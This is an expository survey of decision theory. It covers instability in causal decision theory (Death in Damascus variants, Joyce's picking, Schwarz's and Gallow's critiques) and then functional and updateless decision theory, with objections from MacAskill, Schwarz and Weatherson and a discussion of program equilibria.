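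At first Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion. That puts h above one half, and causal decision theory recommends shooting. Egan finds this plainly irrational. Armendt answers that the advice was right for the beliefs Mary had then. When she notices that she is inclined to shoot, h falls, and the theory recommends not shooting. A rational choice should use everything she believes when she makes it.

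This seems a good answer to Egan, but it can leave Mary with h at exactly one half and no reason to prefer either option. In his chapter in Ahmed's volume, Joyce proposes a way to choose in such a tie. Gallow explains the proposal with a version of Ahmed's case. You must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one they expected you to choose. You can instead pay a small sum to settle the choice by an unpredictable coin toss.

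On Joyce's account, you deliberate until you are equally likely to choose the left or the right vial and certain not to pay. Each vial then seems to have a 50% chance of being poisoned. You then *pick*, which means letting a process that ignores the utilities select one of the tied options. Joyce calls picking "inherently arational". Finding yourself about to pick the left vial is evidence that it holds the poison, but you don't have to reconsider, because your deliberation is over. By the same method, the agent in Frustrating Boxes would pick a box.

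Joyce suggests that paying for the coin seems attractive because people confuse this problem with a two-stage one, in which you first decide whether to use the coin and pick a vial later if you decline. In the two-stage problem, causal decision theory does recommend paying, because declining would cause you to pick later, with a 60% chance of picking the poison.

Gallow doubts that the two problems differ in a way that could justify different advice. In both, you deliberate before a picking process that is biased towards poison, and rational deliberation can either allow or prevent that process. If the bias is a reason to avoid picking in one problem, it is hard to see why it is not a reason in the other. Joyce can reply that leaving the matter to a later pick is an option only in the two-stage problem, where his theory implies that you should not take it. But his theory also implies that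 you should still pick in the one-stage problem, so this difference seems too small to justify the different advice.

### When the predictor foresees indecision

Schwarz asks exactly what Death can foresee in Ahmed's case. The table gives average payoffs for an evidential theorist and for a causal theorist who stays undecided until something breaks the tie.

| Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
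|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Causal decision theory does better in the first two cases and worse only in the third, which is the one Ahmed needs. But Schwarz denies that the theory recommends indecision even in the third case. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, no choice or state of indecision is stable. A traveler who stays undecided is certain to die, but he still thinks each city equally likely to be safe, so going straight to either would be worth 5, and indecision is no longer an equilibrium. Choosing a city is not an equilibrium either, because a traveler who is sure he will go to one city expects Death there and prefers the other. Nor is paying, because a traveler who is sure he will pay thinks he could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of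 survival and keep the fee.

Such a predictor violates ordinary game theory's assumption that players' chance devices are independent, so that the probability of any pair of moves is the product of the separate probabilities. If the traveler and Death each choose a city with probability one half, and their choices are independent, they meet half the time. If Death can foresee how the traveler's randomizing comes out, they always meet, and the mixture is worth −100 instead of −50. The traveler still has no influence over Death, but the two outcomes are no longer evidentially independent once the mixtures are fixed. In his proof that deliberation always has an equilibrium, Skyrms also values indecision as a weighted average of the options, which is correct only if nobody can exploit how the indecision is resolved.

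Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* sharpens the difficulty with a case in which Death foresees 60% of firm decisions but every outcome of indecision. The traveler therefore has a 40% chance of survival if he firmly chooses a city and none if he dithers. Neither choice of city is ratifiable, though it is tempting to tell him to choose either one. Schwarz considers several responses, including that every option is irrational, that decision theory gives no answer, and that some backup rule should apply, but does not settle on one. In a comment on the post, Gallow replies that equilibrium theorists should not treat indecision as an option at all, or their theory will both require and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that it is not an option but maintains that a theory recommending indecision must take its bad consequences into account.

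Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be a bad guide. In a problem from Skyrms that Harper discusses, you choose one of three shells and keep the money under it. How much money is under each shell depends on a very good predictor's forecast of your choice.

| | Forecast: shell 1 | Forecast: shell 2 | Forecast: shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
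| Shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable choice without randomizing, and it pays ten cents. Harper's solution is to randomize between shells 2 and 3. Choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 gives an expected $73 if the predictor knows the mixture but not its result. If the predictor can foresee the result, the mixture is no longer stable, and in every remaining stable state you are almost certain to take the ten cents. Yet taking shell 2 would nearly always pay $10. Schwarz finds a similar case of his own hard to judge, because a causal theorist can defend the bad option the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes. But with a predictor like this, the argument for insisting on ratifiability looks much weaker than in an ordinary game.

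### Recent replies

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) argues that the appeal of the $40 envelope comes from dislike of risk. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory, which values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². At even odds, each of Spencer's boxes is then worth $100 × ¼ = $25 to that person, who takes the envelope without using evidence from their own choice.

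In the original 2019 version, which Solomon discusses, the predictor puts $50 in each box if it forecasts "envelope". A person who is sure of that forecast will want a box however cautious she is, so the envelope is not ratifiable. Spencer's coin toss fixes this by making each box a gamble worth $25 to her even if she is sure of the forecast. Solomon's reply makes the envelope reasonable only for people who dislike risk, but the poor record of box-takers seems to count against taking a box whatever one's attitude to risk. Solomon answers that causal theorists already reject arguments from such records. He also accepts that risk aversion cannot explain Ahmed's case, where the coin offers the same gamble as going straight to a city, minus the coin's fee.

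Other philosophers want a theory whose advice does not shift as people make up their minds. Gallow and David Barnett each propose comparing how strongly two options support themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A's score is U(A given A) − U(B given A), and the agent should choose the option with the higher score. For the traveler with a mother in Damascus, staying scores about −95 and leaving about −105, so he should stay. In Newcomb's problem, taking two boxes scores +$1,000 and taking one scores −$1,000. Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to instability are generally hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

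In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* (2024), Gallow proves that, given modest assumptions, no stable decision theory satisfies the sure thing principle. A stable theory ranks options only by their values in each state and the probability of each state given each act. The principle concerns events that one's choice cannot influence. If two acts are equally rational supposing that such an event does not happen, one may compare them by supposing that it does. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies the principle but gives unstable advice. Skyrms's and Joyce's equilibrium theories violate it, so causal theorists who adopt them to cope with instability give up some of the reasoning that made their view attractive.

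Gallow's paper also describes an unstable problem with no opponent. A time traveler wants to save the library of Alexandria and can stop one of two Roman generals, only one of whom has orders to start the fire. The library burned and history cannot change, so whichever general she stops, she will have reason to think she should have stopped the other. Tossing a coin would not help, because the library burns however it lands. Since no second player has a strategy that could balance hers, an equilibrium between players cannot explain what she should do.

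## What functional and updateless decision theory say about other agents

Causal decision theory lets a player learn about a twin or a predictor from her own inclinations, but she must hold the other's choice fixed when she compares her options. Functional and updateless decision theory drop that requirement when the other's choice comes from a copy or a model of her own reasoning. There is no sign that Stalnaker's chapter and these theories influenced each other. None of the three published descriptions of the chapter mentions either theory, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) lists earlier writers with similar ideas, including Spohn, but not Stalnaker. It does take its general formula for expected utility from Gibbard and Harper, who developed Stalnaker's proposal, so the theories are at least close enough to compare.

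### Choosing the output of a procedure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes a person's beliefs and goals and returns an act. They think the person should ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome.

This matters when something else computes the same function. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. Likewise, a twin who reasons exactly as Ann does will reach Ann's conclusion, and a predictor with an accurate model of her reasoning can reach it before she does. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*.

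Their formulas use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operator "do", which sets one variable to a chosen value and changes only what depends on it. If V is the value of the outcome, the two theories choose the a that maximizes:

- causal: E(V | do(my act = a))
- functional: E(V | do(the output of my decision function = a))

Functional decision theory still ignores many correlations that evidential decision theory uses. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the example of a homeowner who hears a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. Causal and functional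 theorists both refuse. The functional theorist refuses because her decision procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites.

### What Ann may hold fixed

In Stalnaker's models, Ann holds Bob's move fixed when she compares her strategies. A functional decision theorist also holds it fixed if Bob's decision procedure is unrelated to Ann's. But if Bob uses the same procedure as Ann, the functional theorist thinks it is a mistake to imagine that procedure returning "defect" for her and "cooperate" for him.

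In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) trace the disagreement between causal and functional decision theorists to two ways of imagining a change in one's policy. Suppose two agents have identical source code that compiles into the same policy. The causal theorist imagines a different physical result in one machine, which changes only that agent's policy, whereas the functional theorist imagines the code compiling differently wherever it runs, which changes both.

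Stalnaker's 1972 formula does not by itself rule out the second, since it refers to what would be the case if one acted, not to causes. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* that if functional theorists only mean that "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is true, they hold a special case of causal decision theory as Stalnaker conceived it. They would disagree with Stalnaker only about how probable that conditional is.

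Functional decision theory goes further, however, because it requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function returned something it does not return. There is no possible world where that happens, so Stalnaker's nearest-world account of conditionals cannot determine what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method either. Their formula requires a map of what depends on the function's output, and they say that working out how to draw one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

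### Twins, Death and a predicting opponent

In a prisoner's dilemma between perfect twins, the functional theorist compares a payoff of 3 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, so she cooperates. An evidential theorist also cooperates, but only while she is unsure what Bob, her twin, will do. The functional theorist cooperates even when she is certain that Bob will cooperate, because she supposes that if her procedure had returned "defect", his would have too.

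In Death in Damascus, Soares and Levinstein value the traveler's life at $1,000 and charge $1 for the trip to Aleppo. Death has already run the traveler's decision procedure and will be in whichever city it selects. A traveler who follows functional decision theory expects to die either way, so he stays in Damascus to save the dollar. His choice is stable because he never imagines changing cities while Death stays put. On Joyce's account, a causal deliberator ends up 50.05% confident of staying. Soares and Levinstein assume that such a deliberator then acts at random with those odds, and so sometimes pays a dollar to die in Aleppo. The functional theorist would buy an unpredictable coin for $1, since it is worth $499 and choosing a city directly is worth nothing.

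Soares and Levinstein add a case that does not depend on any particular causal account of instability. The traveler can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 after costs because it includes a conversation with the gods, and surviving is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, either city would be better than Olympus, so every standard causal theory rules out the climb, while functional and evidential theorists climb and collect the $500. Soares and Levinstein regard this as a decisive objection to causal decision theory. But causal theorists already accept doing worse in Newcomb's problem for the sake of dominance, and they can give the same defense here.

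Harper's two-by-two game has the same structure if the column player accurately models the row player's reasoning and makes the best response to it. If the row player's procedure returns A1, the model also returns A1, the column player chooses B1, and the row player gets 3. If it returns A2, the column player chooses B2 and the row player gets 2. Functional decision theory therefore recommends A1. It also gives a reason to expect B1 given A1, which the original game lacks, because the row player is imagining a different result of her reasoning rather than a slip that would surprise her opponent. If the model is right with probability p, A1 is worth 3p and A2 is worth 2p + 10(1 − p), so A1 is better only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

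A causal theorist still chooses A2, because the forecast is already fixed. But if the column player sees the row player's move before responding, the row player influences that response. She can no longer get the payoffs of 10 or 0, so a causal theorist also chooses A1.

| How the column player chooses | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no link to the row player's choice | A2 | A2 | A2 |
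| By an accurate forecast from an outward sign, such as nationality | A2 | A1 | A2 |
| By an accurate model of the row player's reasoning | A2 | A1 | A1 |
| By seeing the row player's move | A1 | A1 | A1 |

Functional decision theorists treat a player whose choice has been modeled like one whose choice has been observed. Causal decision theorists reply that only a player whose choice has been observed has already moved, and that the row player in the third case can still choose.

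### Choosing a policy in advance

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives all its memories and observations as input and must return an output. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that may call the algorithm in more than one place. The algorithm should return the output whose logical consequences across all those programs it most prefers, without first discarding the programs that its input rules out.

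Dai's main example is *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose you see heads. Causal and evidential theorists keep their money, since paying gains them nothing. An agent running Dai's algorithm pays, because with a perfect predictor the policy of paying had an expected value before the toss of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

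Dai later revised the theory so that the algorithm chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule. For every function f from inputs to outputs, compute

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is how probable the algorithm judges E to be if it implements f. Then act on the best f.

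*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, shows why the revision matters. An agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using the first version may take $10 if it expects that it would have done so after the other result. An agent using the revised version compares policies and always takes $20.

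The wiki entry also contrasts updateless decision theory with standard game theory. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, though hunting him down would do her more harm than good. If Bob believes her, he does not steal, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists usually reject this equilibrium because Alice would have no reason to carry out the threat after a theft. Stalnaker's perfect rationality also rules it out, because Alice's strategy would be bad if she were wrong about Bob. An updateless Alice carries out the threat if having that policy makes theft unlikely enough.

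### Whether success is the right test

The main argument for these theories is that people who follow them do better. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, another chapter of Ahmed's volume, defends this kind of argument by comparing decision theorists to scientists testing a drug. If an experiment varies acts and holds the boxes' contents fixed, taking both boxes does better. If it instead varies the decision theories that people follow, theories that recommend taking one box do better. Greene thinks much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which experiment to run, and favors the second. Both experiments measure causal effects, so preferring the second does not require an evidential view.

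Greene does not think this test favors evidential decision theory overall. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the person will leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Causal and evidential theorists would take both boxes, so they usually find the second one empty. A functional theorist would leave the $1,000, and so usually finds the million. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold here.

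One worry is that someone could design a problem to reward any theory, however silly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a predictor who rewards people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it predicts, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) argues that evidential theorists, at least, cannot appeal to success. In his example, a player sees a fair coin land and announces "up" or "down". A demon that has accurately predicted the player's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If it can learn nothing from the announcement, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs are as follows.

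| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential theorist expects 34 from "up", because the demon will have forecast "up" both times and will guess at random. She expects 44 from "down", which reveals how the coin landed, so she says "down" and averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow's version of causal decision theory also recommends "up" after tails, and its followers average 127.

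Weatherson's argument is not aimed at Greene, and he exempts theories like Soares and Levinstein's from it. Someone who chooses a whole policy in advance does as well as possible in his game. She picks "always up", and if the prize of 400 fell below 60, she would switch to the evidential theorist's policy, which would then have the higher average. But to succeed in this way, she must accept 34 instead of 44 after tails because of a prize that she could have won only after heads. Weatherson holds that such a prize cannot determine the right choice in a theory that judges choices by their consequences. Greene's success argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already think that a choice should be judged as part of a policy.

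### Objections to the functional theory

Schwarz objects to this feature. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and no one will blackmail you again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because a blackmailer who could reliably predict your response would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz answers that not being blackmailed is no longer an option. Among people who face this choice, those who pay do far better. People who follow functional decision theory do better only if one also counts the blackmail they avoid.

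He adds that a designer could get many of the same benefits by changing what agents care about. Suppose Ann, in the prisoner's dilemma, values Bob's payoff as much as her own. If Bob cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to her and defecting 4. If he defects, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 2. She therefore cooperates even if she follows causal decision theory.

In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. This seems a bad reason to have children, and it arises because the theory's recommendation depends on the choices of everyone who has ever followed it, not only the man's own.

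Schwarz also doubts that the theory's central supposition makes sense. In mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition, so "if the function returned 'two boxes'" would imply both that the box is full and that it is empty. He asks whether one may hold the function's outputs in other problems fixed while changing its output in this one.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) presents a more dramatic case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because its simulation of you chose the right box, and it left a note explaining this. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your decision procedure returned "left", the simulation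 would have chosen left too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that under any plausible theory, people who are certain of the outcomes should choose the best one.

One answer treats the predictor as a player in a game. Suppose a criminal encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay, because attacking a company that refuses would leave the criminal worse off. A policy of refusing then prevents nearly all attacks. Very rarely, the criminal mispredicts and the company suffers a loss it could have avoided by paying. The bomb is a loss of this kind, and a policy can often do well in a game even though it goes badly in some unlikely situation. This explains why someone might want to be known to take the left box, but it does not show that a person looking at the bomb should take that box. Game theorists who reject Alice's threat would side with MacAskill.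 The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this debate as an impasse.

MacAskill's other objections seem harder to answer. Many predictors do not model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by asking people where they come from. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, yet the appeal of taking one box does not seem to depend on how the predictor works. And in a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, a tiny change would at some point switch the theory's advice from two boxes to one.

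There may be no fact about which processes run the same procedure. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether it gives different answers or the same answers in a different notation depends on how people read the sign. A functional theorist could count two processes as the same only when people can establish the match by comparing code or testing outputs, and follow causal decision theory otherwise. That would make the theory usable, but its advice would still change abruptly at the point where people could establish a match.

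### Programs that read each other

Causal theorists can cooperate too when players can inspect each other's reasoning. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. If Bob submits "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", Ann gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. The same is true of Bob if Ann submits this program, so both submitting it is a Nash equilibrium, known as a *program equilibrium*. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post, stresses that this needs no new decision theory, because what Ann submits causally affects what Bob's program does. The post also mentions less brittle versions that do not require identical code.

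Both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The drivers disagree about which good outcome to aim for.

| | Bob swerves | Bob keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ann keeps going | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Ann and Bob run the same procedure and know it, then under functional decision theory both should swerve. Otherwise each has to choose a policy using prior beliefs about the other. If q is Ann's probability that Bob swerves, her expected payoff is 3q if she keeps going and 1 + q if she swerves, so she keeps going if q is above one half. If Bob also thinks Ann will probably swerve, he keeps going too, and they crash. Conditional programs don't determine a single outcome either, since some program equilibria give the players 2 each and others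 give one of them 3 and the other 1.

Ann could instead wait to learn Bob's policy and adapt to it, but that would encourage him to commit to going straight. According to the forum post, two updateless agents will therefore both avoid acting on information about each other's demands, so they end up playing ordinary simultaneous chicken. Even if they follow the same decision theory, they may have different prior beliefs or describe the problem differently, so neither can assume that its choice determines the other's. An updateless agent can coordinate its responses to heads and tails because a single calculation selects both, but no single calculation selects both Ann's and Bob's choices. Either could commit to an outcome it considers fair and refuse anything worse, but this prevents a crash only if the other has the same idea of fairness or adapts to the commitment. An agent that refuses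 to adapt to others can't be confident that they will adapt to it.
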